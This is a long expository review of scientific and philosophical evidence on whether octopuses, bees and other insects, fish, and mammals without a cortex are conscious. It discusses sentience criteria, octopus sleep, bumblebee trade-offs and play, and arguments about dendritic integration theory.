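In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), a report for the UK government, Birch and colleagues applied eight criteria to over 300 studies to judge whether these animals have feelings such as pain and pleasure. They found the evidence of sentience in octopuses very strong and recommended that UK animal welfare law treat all cephalopods as sentient. The government then extended its sentience bill to cover them.

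Schnell and colleagues, including Birch, later updated the assessment of cephalopods. The table shows how confident they are that each group meets each criterion.

| Criterion | Octopuses | Cuttlefish | Squid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has receptors for harmful stimuli (nociceptors) | Very high | High | High or very high, depending on the species |
| Has brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Very high |
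| Has nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | High | High |
| Responds differently to harm under the influence of painkillers, anaesthetics or its own body chemicals | High | High | High |
| Weighs harm against reward | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Protects the injured part of its body flexibly | Very high | High | Low |
| Learns about harm in sophisticated ways | Very high | Very high | High |
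| Values a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured | Medium | Not tested | Not tested |

The published version, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), reports high or very high confidence that octopuses meet six criteria, cuttlefish six and squid five. The nautilus, a cephalopod with an external shell, reaches that level of confidence on only one, because researchers have hardly studied it. There is no good evidence that any of these groups fails a criterion.

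Some of the best evidence of self-protection comes from Alupay and colleagues, who crushed part of an arm in octopuses. The injured octopuses held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Six hours later, three of the five were wrapping other arms around it. Cuttlefish brush their arms over the site of an acid injection, and lidocaine reduces this behaviour. Injured squid become more sensitive all over their bodies and quicker to flee, but they don't tend the wound. They may feel pain without a definite location, or they may just be more alert.

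The evidence that cephalopods weigh harm against reward is less convincing. Octopuses stop attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones, but researchers have not tested whether the octopuses would put up with more stings for a better meal. Hungry cuttlefish are slower to flee from one kind of simulated predator, but hunger may just make them worse at noticing it.

These scores are not probabilities of consciousness, since an unconscious animal could have nociceptors and nerves connecting them to its brain. Schnell and colleagues acknowledge that no single criterion is conclusive, and they focus on pain because most of the existing research does. Evidence of positive feelings is scarcer, although *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (2025) reports that captive octopuses play.

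An animal could meet the criterion about brain regions without satisfying either the strong or the functional reading of DIT, because a brain could combine information from several senses without doing what coupling does. The evidence that octopuses meet the criterion is also incomplete. Recordings show that signals about injury travel towards an octopus's central brain, but researchers have not directly shown that these signals reach the vertical lobe.

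### Two stages of sleep

Octopus sleep lets researchers compare different states of the same brain, as they do in mammals. *Wake-like skin patterning and neural activity during octopus sleep* (Pophale, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages of sleep in a small nocturnal species. In quiet sleep, the octopuses close their eyes and turn pale. About once an hour, they enter active sleep for roughly a minute, and their eyes and bodies twitch while their skin changes rapidly from one pattern to another.

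Pophale and colleagues tested whether the active periods were really sleep. Weak taps on the tank made octopuses move when they were awake, but not when they were in either stage. After two days without sleep, the octopuses had more active periods. When the researchers interrupted an active period, the next one came about 22 minutes sooner than usual.

Pophale and colleagues also recorded from the brains of octopuses whose heads were held still. They measured local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. During active sleep, this activity resembled waking activity. In quiet sleep the brain was much less active, but the superior frontal lobe and nearby areas produced brief rhythms similar to the sleep spindles of mammals. They found no equivalent of the slow waves that spread across large areas of the mammalian brain in deep sleep.

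Active sleep resembles the rapid eye movement sleep in which people often dream, and the octopuses' skin patterns during it closely match those they display when awake. The octopuses might be dreaming, but the researchers suggest other explanations, such as practising control of the skin or reactivating memories, neither of which has to involve experience. We associate rapid eye movement sleep with dreams because people describe their dreams when they wake, and octopuses can't give such reports.

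These results show that a brain without a cortex or thalamus can switch between states that resemble a mammal's in some respects. They can't show whether the octopus's neurons also decouple in quiet sleep, because a local field potential doesn't reveal whether a signal fades inside a single cell. The octopuses also had no task to perform, so these recordings, unlike those from crows, can't link brain activity to what the animal noticed or missed.

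Anaesthesia is even harder to interpret. Ethanol and magnesium chloride both make octopuses unresponsive, but they also suppress activity in nerves outside the brain. An anaesthetised octopus may be unconscious, or it may still be conscious while its brain receives few signals from its body and sends few back.

### Whether an octopus is one subject or several

A severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinch or acid, but not from a gentle touch. The arm must organise this response itself. Rethink Priorities' *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds* reports that Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks we should consider whether an octopus is "a being with multiple selves", one for the central brain and one for each arm. A less radical possibility is that an octopus has one mind whose experiences are not fully unified. *The octopus and the unity of consciousness* (Carls-Diamante, 2017) argues that if the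 structure of consciousness follows that of the nervous system, octopus consciousness may lack the unity we usually assume.

The case for nine minds relies partly on a comparison with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Some philosophers think that such a patient has two streams of consciousness. This is at least plausible, because a person can remain conscious with only one working hemisphere. There is no comparable reason to think that an octopus arm could be conscious alone. An arm can pull away from acid without the brain, but this is weak evidence of consciousness because human reflexes also work without the brain.

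Some behaviour suggests that octopuses integrate information from their arms. They can combine what they see with information from an arm to guide that arm through a maze. In Crook's experiment, acid in one arm changed which chamber the octopus chose, and the animal had to tell the chambers apart by sight. This is some evidence of a single decision-maker, although it might have little access to what goes on within each arm.

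*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) points out that octopuses without their inferior frontal system, a group of lobes in the central brain involved in touch, can still swim away from harm and learn from electric shocks paired with things they see. The paper argues that if octopuses felt pain, it would have to arise separately in several parts of the brain, which is unlikely. But this conclusion doesn't follow if a region can use pain without producing it, because damage to that region could then prevent one kind of learning while leaving the pain intact.

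If DIT's idea of self-sustaining activity across a whole system were extended to octopuses, most processing in the arms would probably count as unconscious, like processing in our cerebellum. The octopus would then be a single subject, located in the central brain. But an arm has many neurons and relatively few connections to the brain. If activity could sustain itself within an arm, the same idea might imply that the arm was a separate subject. DIT doesn't specify how large such a system must be, or how isolated it must be to count as separate.

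The number of conscious subjects in an octopus matters mainly to the functional reading of dendritic integration theory (DIT), because it affects whether researchers should look for an equivalent of dendritic coupling in the central brain, in the arms or in the connections between them.

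## Evidence from bees, flies and other insects

Insects are as distantly related to us as octopuses are, and their brains are much smaller. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, put a honeybee's brain at fewer than a million neurons, compared with 68 million in a mouse's and 86 billion in ours. Whether insects experience anything is more disputed than whether birds or octopuses do. Some researchers argue that insects have experiences, on the grounds that their brains are organised like the oldest parts of ours, while others base the same conclusion on what bees can do.

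### The insect brain

Signals from an insect's eyes and antennae go first to sensory lobes at the front and sides of the brain. From there, many of them reach the mushroom bodies, which support learning and memory. Experience changes the connections of cells inside the mushroom bodies, so a smell that once came with sugar later has a different effect on the neurons that receive those cells' signals.

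The central complex, in the middle of the brain, tracks the insect's position and heading. It uses information from polarised skylight, moving objects and the body, and corrects visual input for the insect's own movement. Insects need it to steer and to reach for things.

A large region called the protocerebrum connects these parts and passes commands towards the muscles. Small clusters of neurons there adjust activity according to whether the insect is hungry or sleepy, or has just found a reward. The human nucleus accumbens, part of our reward system, is larger than a whole honeybee brain, yet a bee performs similar functions with a few neurons.

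### An argument from the midbrain

Andrew Barron, a biologist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, first made their case in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They rely on Björn Merker's 2007 proposal that basic human experience depends on the midbrain and surrounding structures, not on the cortex.

Merker's hypothesis starts from the problem that any animal's movements change what it senses. When you turn your head, the image of the room sweeps across your retina, but you don't see the room move, because your brain allows for the turn. An animal with several senses can allow for its own movements most efficiently by building one model of itself in its surroundings, instead of correcting each sense separately. If the model also includes the animal's needs, the animal can use it to decide, for example, whether to approach water or flee from a predator. According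 to Merker, this model makes experience possible by giving the animal a point of view.

Barron and Klein's argument runs as follows:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain and nearby structures combine information about the animal's surroundings, movements and needs in one model.
2. Such a model is enough for the capacity to have experiences.
3. An insect's brain builds a model of the same kind.
4. So insects have the capacity to have experiences.

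The table shows which parts of the two brains they compare.

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain | Central complex |
| Tracking the body's needs | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of neurons in and around the protocerebrum |
| Learning what matters | Several parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
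| Choosing between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

Klein and Barron do not extend the argument to every animal with a nervous system, and conclude that neither jellyfish nor nematodes have experiences. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, but each sense organ steers its own part of the body. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a centralised nervous system but no spatial senses. A hungry nematode moves around more, but at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to where it found food before.

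### Whether a midbrain is enough

Most of the evidence for Merker's hypothesis comes from people. Damage to the cortex can remove a whole category of experience, such as colour, but Klein and Barron know of no part of the cortex whose loss reliably ends experience altogether. Experience is much more sensitive to midbrain damage. They add that many anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and that patients regain consciousness after anaesthesia or coma as subcortical structures become active again.

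This evidence suggests that human consciousness needs the midbrain, but not that the midbrain is enough. The midbrain could support the activity that produces consciousness without producing it itself. The findings on anaesthesia are also compatible with DIT, because a drug that acts on the thalamus, which lies below the cortex, could end experience by decoupling cortical cells.

The neuroscientist Brian Key rejects the hypothesis completely. In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016), he writes that no scientifically plausible theory locates experience in the midbrain. Key, Zalucki and Brown add in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) that removing the superior colliculus from rodents and primates has only modest effects on conscious vision, while damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people blind.

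Klein and Barron anticipated much of this in *Insect consciousness* (2016), their reply to 19 commentaries. They distinguish the capacity to have experiences from the contents of those experiences, and agree that in people the cortex does much to shape the contents. This distinction answers the example of blindness, because someone who goes blind still hears sounds and feels pain. But it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since they can count any loss short of total unconsciousness as a loss of contents. If cortical damage did end all experience, they would say it did so by affecting the structures below the cortex.

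Mallatt and Feinberg, who mostly support the argument, suggest a compromise in which the cortex, as it evolved, may have taken over functions that older structures once performed. A person might then need a cortex to be conscious, while an insect would not. Klein and Barron accept that this could be true, but it would weaken their case because the human midbrain would no longer be an example of a midbrain that supports experience by itself.

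Other commentators asked why a bee couldn't build the model and still feel nothing. Klein and Barron suspect that this question rests on a rule from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, that one shouldn't explain behaviour by a "higher" mental process if a "lower" one will do. They reply that the rule counts against insects only if experience is a higher process, which is part of what they dispute. Their reply is a good reason not to presume that bees are unconscious, but it isn't evidence that they are conscious.

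### Whether an insect's brain does the same job

Merker himself left insects out in 2007. He thought the insect brain received sensory signals, while clusters of neurons further down the body selected the insect's actions. Klein and Barron call this view outdated, because small lesions near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start actions of its own. They answer the objection that a million neurons are too few by arguing that only the organisation matters, and that insects have enough neurons to support it.

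Key and colleagues object that Barron and Klein are looking for the wrong brain function. In their view, a brain experiences a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus, which it achieves by predicting that processing at several levels. They looked for the connections this requires in the fruit fly's pathways for harmful stimuli and did not find them. They conclude that fruit flies, and insects with similar brains, cannot feel pain, though they acknowledge that their model or the known wiring of the fly may be incomplete.

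Key had earlier proposed a simpler version of this test, in which one network monitors another and summarises what the senses detect. Klein and Barron replied that insects have networks that summarise sensory signals, and others that feed signals back to the sensory lobes, but they doubted that this would satisfy Key. Both sides want to find the computation that experience requires, wherever in the brain it takes place. But Key and colleagues' requirement is no better established than Merker's, and a fly could meet just one of the two.

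### Trading heat against sugar

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without pain. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bees do more than react to harm by reflex. It gave 41 bumblebees a choice between feeders that differed in sweetness and heat. Each bee had four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two, which were a different colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. The bees foraged first with every feeder at room temperature, then with the first pair heated to 55 °C.

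When all four feeders were equally sweet, the bees took half their meals from one pair before it was heated and 30% once it was hot. They were more willing to put up with heat when the cool feeders held weaker sugar. The bees fed less at the pair with 40% sugar as the other pair got sweeter, and this decline was steeper when the 40% pair was hot. The statistical evidence for the steeper decline is modest (p = 0.039, from 32 bees).

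The bees seem to have decided before landing, which counts against explaining this as a reflex in which heat drove them away after they landed and strong sugar weakened the reaction. The average number of times they landed without feeding fell from 2.45 on their first trip to 1.09 on their last, which suggests that they had learned what the colours and positions meant. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes a follow-up in which the feeders were empty during the test. The bees still chose in the same pattern, although only ten were tested.

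The design leaves open a slightly more complex explanation that doesn't involve experience. Suppose a bee's memory assigns each colour a value, which sugar raises and heat lowers, and the bee flies to the colour with the higher value. Such a bee would behave as these bees did even if the heat didn't hurt. Brown and Birch point out that much of the brain's integration of information is unconscious, and they are not sure that anyone has studied whether people need consciousness to make such trade-offs. In a separate commentary, Brown suggests that pain may even make these trade-offs harder by drawing attention away from everything else.

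Nematodes, which have only 302 neurons, also make trade-offs. They are more likely to cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose if the smell of food beyond it is stronger, or if they haven't eaten for a few hours. If Klein and Barron's theory is right, nematodes have no experiences, so a simple trade-off isn't a reliable sign of experience. The bees' trade-off also required them to remember what each colour meant. Brown and Birch think researchers should refine the test by asking what kind of trade-off an animal makes and how, rather than abandon it because nematodes pass.

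*In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) noted that nobody had reported bees persistently grooming an injured part of the body. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues later reported in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024) that bumblebees protect themselves in response to harmful stimuli.

### Rolling balls for no reward

Researchers who had trained bumblebees to roll balls for food noticed that the bees also rolled them without a reward. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues investigated why in *Do bumble bees play?* (2022). They connected a nest to a feeding area by a clear path, with nine loose wooden balls on one side and nine fixed balls on the other. Over 18 days, 45 bees rolled balls 910 times, including 117 times by one bee. The bees entered the two sides about equally often before they first rolled a ball. Afterwards they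 made 1,467 visits to the loose balls and 952 to the fixed ones.

The researchers considered several practical reasons for this behaviour:

- The bees were not obviously looking for food, since they kept rolling balls after they had found the feeders and never extended their tongues to the balls.
- They were not clearing the way, because they rolled balls in all directions, including towards the path.
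- The males were not trying to mate with the balls, because they never exposed their genitalia while holding one.

In a second experiment, bees that were at most three days old at the start rolled balls 11 times on average, compared with four times for bees more than ten days old. Young mammals also tend to play more than older ones.

In a third experiment, 42 bees walked to their food through a yellow chamber or a blue one, which the researchers swapped every 20 minutes. Only one colour of chamber contained balls. When the bees later chose between the two chambers, both now empty, they tended to prefer the colour that had contained balls. Galpayage Dona and colleagues conclude that rolling is rewarding in itself. But the other chamber had contained nothing, so the bees may have preferred a chamber with objects in it, whether or not they could roll them. Putting fixed balls in the other chamber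 would have tested this.

Rolling balls may be rewarding to bees without being pleasant, because a reward in this sense is anything that makes an animal repeat what it did or return to where it did it. Young bees could have an inherited tendency to handle objects, which might be useful practice for handling flowers, and a signal in the brain could reinforce this tendency without any pleasure. The experiments make the obvious practical explanations unlikely, but they were not designed to distinguish reinforcement from enjoyment.

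### Recognising a shape by another sense

In 2020, Solvi and colleagues tested whether bumblebees can recognise by sight a shape they know only by touch. Some bees learned in darkness to tell cubes from spheres, with sugar offered at only one of the two shapes. They could still tell the shapes apart in the light, when a barrier kept them from touching the objects. Other bees learned the shapes by sight and could then tell them apart by touch.

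A bee could not have done this if it had stored only a visual pattern or only a sequence of sensations in its legs and antennae. Its brain must hold some information about shape that both senses can use. That information could be as simple as whether an object has edges, and the brain could use it without the bee experiencing the shape. The experiment therefore rules out the simplest kind of learned association, but not unconscious recognition. It is stronger evidence for Klein and Barron's claim that an insect's brain combines the senses than for their claim that combining them is enough for experience.

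### Moods, doubts and the current position

In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review many other experiments, including one in which bumblebees learned that a blue target held sugar water and a green one didn't. When the bees then met a turquoise target, those that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew to it faster, as if they expected more from it. In *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017) suggest that the sugar simply increased the bees' motivation to feed. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is a mental state too, and cite later work that favours an emotion-like bias as the explanation. But motivation could change a bee's behaviour without the bee feeling it.

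Barron and a colleague also found that honeybees could leave a task when the choice was hard, and that doing so improved their success rate. This could mean that the bees knew when they were unsure. Klein and Barron are cautious about this evidence, even though it supports their view, because a bee might leave by default whenever two options attract it equally, without representing its uncertainty.

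Cockroaches show more clearly how misleading behaviour can be. An animal that has repeatedly received shocks it couldn't escape may later stop trying to escape, even when it could. This looks like despair, but Chittka and colleagues report that researchers have produced the same behaviour in headless cockroaches.

Critics often say that someone could program an unconscious robot to do everything the bees do. Chittka and colleagues answer that evolution doesn't build animals the way engineers build robots. They add that if insects can learn, pay attention and solve problems without consciousness, it is unclear why humans need it for these things. The comparison with robots can't show that bees are unconscious, since it would apply equally to mice. Their second argument is weaker, because human brains may rely on consciousness for tasks that an insect's brain performs in another way, just as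 humans need lungs to get oxygen and fish don't.

When a light flashes several times in one colour and then in another, a fly's brain responds to the change, but human brains respond to such simple changes even when people are unconscious. In people, awareness is more closely linked to a response to a break in a longer pattern, such as hearing the same sequence of tones three times, each ending on a note that differs from the rest, and then a sequence that doesn't. A test with this kind of break would be informative but has not yet been done on flies. Chittka and colleagues recommend testing insects with both kinds of change.

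They conclude that insect experience is "at least plausible" and that the evidence is making it more probable, but that no single experiment demonstrates it. Klein and Barron later argued in *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) that collecting behavioural markers will never be fully satisfying, because even a convincing list would not explain how or why insects are conscious. Overgaard is more pessimistic, and holds in *Insect Consciousness* (2021) that no available empirical method can establish whether insects are conscious.

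### What conscious bees would mean for DIT

Defenders of the strong reading can accept that crows are conscious and still look for a version of the layer 5 neuron in the crow's hyperpallium. Insects, like octopuses, have no pallium, so a conscious bee would refute the strong reading.

Bees would also constrain the functional reading, because their brains, with fewer than a million neurons, would have to do whatever coupling does in mammals. A defender of this reading would need to describe coupling's function in a way that fits bees but not a nematode weighing the smell of food against a harmful barrier. Whether feedback signals and anaesthesia in flies point to such a function is a separate question.

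How easily DIT can accommodate insect consciousness also depends on why someone accepts it. A person convinced by the bumblebees' behaviour can keep the mammalian reading. Barron and Klein's argument, however, starts from the claim that structures below the cortex are enough to give mammals the capacity for experience. On the mammalian reading, a working midbrain is not enough without coupled layer 5 neurons. Barron and Klein could reply that the midbrain supplies only the capacity, and that a mammal needs its cortex to use it. But if a mammal's midbrain can't produce any experience without layer 5 neurons, it is much less clear that the similar structures in a bee could produce experience by themselves.

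## The case for denying consciousness to animals without a cortex

The strong reading of dendritic integration theory (DIT) implies that octopuses and bees feel nothing. It implies the same about crows, unless some of their neurons turn out to be equivalent to layer 5 cells. The best argument for accepting this is that people with cortical damage can lose an experience but keep some of the behaviour that usually goes with it. If people can behave this way without the experience, other animals may be able to as well.

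### What people can do without experience

People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can correctly guess what is there. They also avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats in the blind area, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau notes in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, published in The Transmitter. Michel reports in *Fish and Microchips* that they can even move their eyes to a target they aren't aware of. Someone who watched them walk around a chair would conclude that they had seen it. We know otherwise only because they can tell us what they see, which animals can't do.

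Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2014), in *Can fish really feel pain?*, make a similar argument about pain. They cite hand operations in which an anaesthetic blocks the arm's nerves. The patient can watch the surgeon cut without feeling anything, although the injury strongly excites the nociceptors. This shows that active nociceptors are not enough for pain. But the signals never reach the brain, so the example is weak evidence about how much a brain can do unconsciously.

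Rose and colleagues have more relevant evidence from decerebrate rats, which have lost everything above the midbrain, including the cortex and the thalamus. These rats still struggle against a feeding tube and push at it with their paws. When injected, they cry out, try to bite the syringe and lick the spot afterwards, just as an intact rat does. Rose and colleagues consider all of this unconscious, and conclude that behaviour can be organised, purposeful and directed at a wound without any pain. They also point out that mammals with a severed spinal cord can learn simple associations, so learning to avoid harm isn't proof of pain either.

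This argument would apply to much of the evidence from octopuses and insects. An octopus that strips the skin from the site of an acid injection is behaving similarly to a rat that licks such a site. Rose and colleagues suggest that animals that appear to weigh harm against reward may be following unconscious "if–then" rules, and the same could be true of bumblebees that tolerate heat for better sugar. They borrow the psychologist Timothy Wilson's idea of an "adaptive unconscious", which assesses dangers, sets goals and starts actions without our awareness, and argue that it could account for even the most complex social behaviour of fish.

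But the examples are not equally good, because a person with blindsight can report seeing nothing, whereas a decerebrate rat cannot report what it experiences. Rose and colleagues infer that the rat is unconscious on the grounds that people need a cortex to be conscious. If a rat's midbrain can produce experience, the rat's struggling is not an example of unconscious behaviour. The stronger evidence comes from people who have lost one kind of experience but are otherwise conscious and still have most of their cortex. It shows that a brain can do some things unconsciously, but not that it could control all of an animal's behaviour unconsciously.

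### Arguments from the anatomy of fish and birds

The best-known argument for denying consciousness to animals without a cortex concerns fish. In *The Neurobehavioral Nature of Fishes and the Question of Awareness and Pain* (2002), Rose concluded that fish cannot be aware of fear because their brains lack the necessary cortical structures. In their later paper, Rose and colleagues defend this reasoning with an example from colour vision. If we could not test a fish's colour vision by watching its behaviour, but knew that its eyes contained only one light-sensitive pigment, we would still have good reason to doubt that it saw colours. They think the absence of a cortex justifies a similar doubt about pain.

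The comparison with colour vision is helpful but incomplete. Colour vision needs more than one pigment because no eye with a single pigment can distinguish a change in colour from a change in brightness. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why pain would need a cortex, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the neural processes that generate consciousness are unknown.

Rose and colleagues also note that fish often feed and swim normally within minutes of recovering from the anaesthetic after surgery. The nerve fibres that carry lasting, agonising pain in people are rare in bony fish, and researchers have not found them in the sharks and rays studied so far. They conclude that fish are "unlikely to experience pain". Arlinghaus, in *Debating Fish Pain*, later objected to being described as someone who believes fish feel no pain, and said the question remains uncertain.

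Brian Key, who also denies that flies feel pain, is more definite about fish but reaches a different conclusion about birds. Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, lists what a vertebrate brain needs for experience:

- separate regions for the different senses;
- maps of the body or the visual field;
- several layers;
- columns of connected neurons that process the same part of a stimulus;
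- strong connections within and between regions.

Key accepts "functionally analogous counterparts" of these features. Birds lack a layered cortex, but Key thinks regions of the bird pallium act like its layers and concludes that birds appear to have the machinery for experience. Key thinks fish lack this machinery because visual and other signals spread diffusely across the fish pallium instead of going to separate, mapped areas.

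A defender of the strong reading therefore can't use Key's argument against crows. Key starts from the mammalian cortex but requires only that other vertebrates have something that functions like it. Rose and colleagues are closer to the strong reading, because they hold that only mammals have the structures essential for conscious pain. Taken literally, their claim rules out conscious pain in birds too, although their paper is about fish.

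Key also offers a way to tell pain from an unconscious reaction. When researchers inject dilute formalin into a rat's paw, the rat shakes and licks it. Decerebrate rats, whose forebrain has been disconnected from the brainstem, do this too. Morphine reduces the behaviour in intact rats but not in decerebrate ones, and injecting morphine directly into certain areas of the cortex also reduces it. Key infers that the intact rat feels pain in its forebrain and that the decerebrate rat's licking is unconscious. This is reasonable, but the experiment only shows where morphine acts on the behaviour, not where the pain is. Instead of relieving pain in the forebrain, morphine might cause the forebrain to suppress a reaction that begins lower in the nervous system.

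### Michel's circularity argument

Michel thinks that neither side of the debate about fish can win it. The opponents of fish pain rely on what Michel, borrowing a name from Dinets, calls the "no cortex, no cry" argument:

1. Anything that feels pain has a neocortex.
2. Fish have no neocortex.
3. So fish do not feel pain.

Those who argue that fish feel pain usually reply that pain is multiply realizable, meaning that people may need a neocortex to feel it but other structures could produce it in fish. The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti compares this to flight, which requires feathers in birds but not in bats.

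Michel grants that pain-like behaviour is a good reason to attribute pain unless there is a "defeater", a good reason to reject the inference. A simple robot could moan when damaged, protect the damaged part and run away, but we would not conclude that it was in pain, because it has nothing like a brain. Those who deny that fish feel pain treat the lack of a neocortex as the same sort of defeater. The appeal to multiple realizability removes this defeater, but it may also remove every other defeater.

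Nineteenth-century physiologists disagreed about whether a decapitated frog could be conscious. If an experimenter put acid on such a frog's thigh, it tried to wipe the acid off with the foot on that side. If the experimenter cut off that foot, the frog tried with the stump, hesitated, and then used the other foot. Pflüger and Lewes concluded that a frog's spinal cord could be conscious. Ferrier and Huxley replied that the frog's behaviour was unconscious. But if pain can have different physical bases, anyone who rules out the spinal cord needs a reason for doing so. The same applies to ruling out a paramecium, a single cell that backs away from acid.

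Defenders of fish pain therefore need a criterion that lets in fish and keeps out headless frogs. An obvious candidate is having a brain. Michel argues that nobody can justify this criterion or any other:

1. To separate plausible from implausible cases of multiple realization, one needs a necessary condition for consciousness.
2. To find out whether a condition is necessary, one has to test whether every conscious creature meets it.
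3. The test requires knowing which creatures meet the condition and which are conscious.
4. But which creatures are conscious is what the debate is about.
5. So nobody can find the criterion.

The same reasoning works against people who deny that fish feel pain. They can't show that every creature needs a neocortex to be conscious without already knowing that fish and other animals without one are unconscious. Once they accept that pain is multiply realizable, meaning that different physical structures can produce it, data about the human cortex can't settle whether fish feel pain.

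Those who deny consciousness to animals without a cortex could refuse to accept that pain can be realized in different kinds of brains. Michel thinks this is reasonable, because the best evidence that something can be realized in several ways is an actual example. To give one for pain, defenders of multiple realization would have to find a creature with a very different brain and know that it feels pain. Opponents would dispute any such example, so defenders can't give them a reason to change their minds.

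Michel traces the problem to how we define pain. A corkscrew is anything that removes corks, so we can easily check whether two differently built devices are both corkscrews. Nociception also has a functional definition. But we define pain by how it feels, and nobody has reduced that feeling to a set of functions. If someone did, researchers could look for those functions in fish, and Michel thinks defenders of fish pain would have to show that fish have them and headless frogs don't. Until then, both sides go beyond the evidence, and we should remain agnostic about fish unless we discover that they meet a sufficient condition for consciousness.

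This last exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Testing whether a condition is sufficient means checking that no unconscious creature meets it, which again requires knowing which creatures are unconscious. If this circularity prevents us from finding necessary conditions, it should also prevent us from finding sufficient ones.

The second step is also demanding. Scientists often apply a conclusion to cases they can't check directly. Astronomers know that distant stars contain helium without collecting any, because helium on Earth produces the same pattern of light and physics explains why. Likewise, researchers could develop a theory from people, who can say what they experience, and then apply it to fish. This would be risky, because no theory of consciousness yet explains the human evidence as well as physics explains the light from helium, but it wouldn't be circular.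 So Michel's argument shows that nobody can currently prove a criterion, but some criteria may still be better supported than others.

The argument is a reason for both defenders and critics of DIT to be less certain. On the strong reading, DIT states a necessary condition for consciousness in all creatures, so defenders can't establish it by examining crows, and critics can't refute it with a crow that seems to see, since a defender will deny that the crow is conscious.

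### Mammals that have lost their cortex

Researchers can study the question within one species by using decorticate rats, which have lost their cortex but keep the parts of the brain below it. These rats have no layer 5 pyramidal neurons, so if they feel anything, both the strong and the mammalian readings of DIT are false.

*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reports that rats whose cortex has been surgically removed can climb, groom, swim, play and defend themselves after they recover. A casual observer would not notice anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage. It also reports that they can mate with normal rats, and that females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups, though they are less capable mothers. Cats that lost their cortex as kittens find their way around by sight and touch, and can learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze.

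The rats are not entirely normal. According to *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, they don't hoard food and they have trouble with some complex tasks. They quickly learn to avoid a source of electric shocks, but they don't bury it in sawdust as intact rats do. This may only mean that they move less skilfully.

People use these results to argue for opposite conclusions. Merker takes them to support the view that the upper brainstem can sustain consciousness without a cortex, in which case fish and birds may be conscious too. But if a rat's behaviour depends so little on its cortex, and human consciousness depends on ours, perhaps even an intact rat is unconscious. *What might decorticate rats tell us* concludes that the results make consciousness look either more widespread or more restricted than we might have thought. They count against the view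 that mammals are generally conscious and other vertebrates are not.

A defender of the strong reading would like to say something close to that view, and can do so by holding that an intact rat is conscious and that losing its cortex ends its experience but changes its behaviour only slightly. This is possible, but it makes behaviour a poor guide to experience even in rodents, and much of the evidence for DIT depends on taking a mouse's lick as a sign that it felt a touch.

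Suzuki and Aru mention this evidence but then set the debate aside to focus on what happens inside cells. One of the two animal studies they cite, by Woods, is about decerebrate rats, which have lost much more than their cortex. Rose and colleagues cite the same study to show that complex behaviour can be unconscious.

Evidence from people is also mixed. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper studied epileptic patients who stayed awake and talking while surgeons removed pieces of their cortex. Merker reports that in 750 operations, Penfield and Jasper were struck by how much cortex a patient could lose without any interruption of consciousness. But each patient kept a good deal of cortex, and a defender of DIT could argue that this was enough for consciousness. Extensive damage to both sides of an adult's cortex usually leads to a vegetative state. Merker suggests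 this is because the damage also disrupts brainstem areas that normally receive signals from the cortex.

A few children grow up with very little cortex. In hydranencephaly, fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres, usually because a blocked blood supply destroyed them before birth. *Hydranencephaly in a Newborn* reports that the condition affects fewer than one in 10,000 newborns. Many of these children die early, but with good care some survive for years or decades.

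Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children in 1999 and judged all of them conscious by the standards of an ordinary neurological examination. Merker later spent a week with five families whose children were ten months to five years old. The children smiled and laughed, cried or arched their backs when displeased, preferred certain toys and tunes, and responded differently to familiar people.

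Michel gives two reasons to be cautious. The first is that some cortex often remains, and nobody measured precisely how much was intact in the children who seemed conscious. Merker had already argued that surviving tissue may be damaged or cut off from the thalamus, and that most areas of the cortex are missing. But even a small working area could matter for DIT, because it might contain coupled layer 5 neurons. The second reason is that the children's behaviour could be unconscious. People with blindsight can follow a target with their eyes without consciously seeing it, and structures below the cortex may produce emotional reactions without any feeling.

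*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes testing whether the children's sleep has phases like our rapid eye movement and deeper sleep. If it does, that would be some evidence that they have experiences, and this evidence wouldn't rely on how they behave when awake. But octopuses also have two stages of sleep, so someone who accepts this test for the children should be willing to count those stages as some evidence that octopuses have experiences.

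It may also matter when someone loses their cortex. Shriver, replying to Key, argues that some cortical areas may play a direct role in a person's pain without being necessary for it, because the brain can reorganise after damage. A child who has never had much cortex may use the rest of the brain in ways that an adult cannot. If so, an adult in a vegetative state doesn't show what is possible for the child, much less for an animal whose species never had a cortex.

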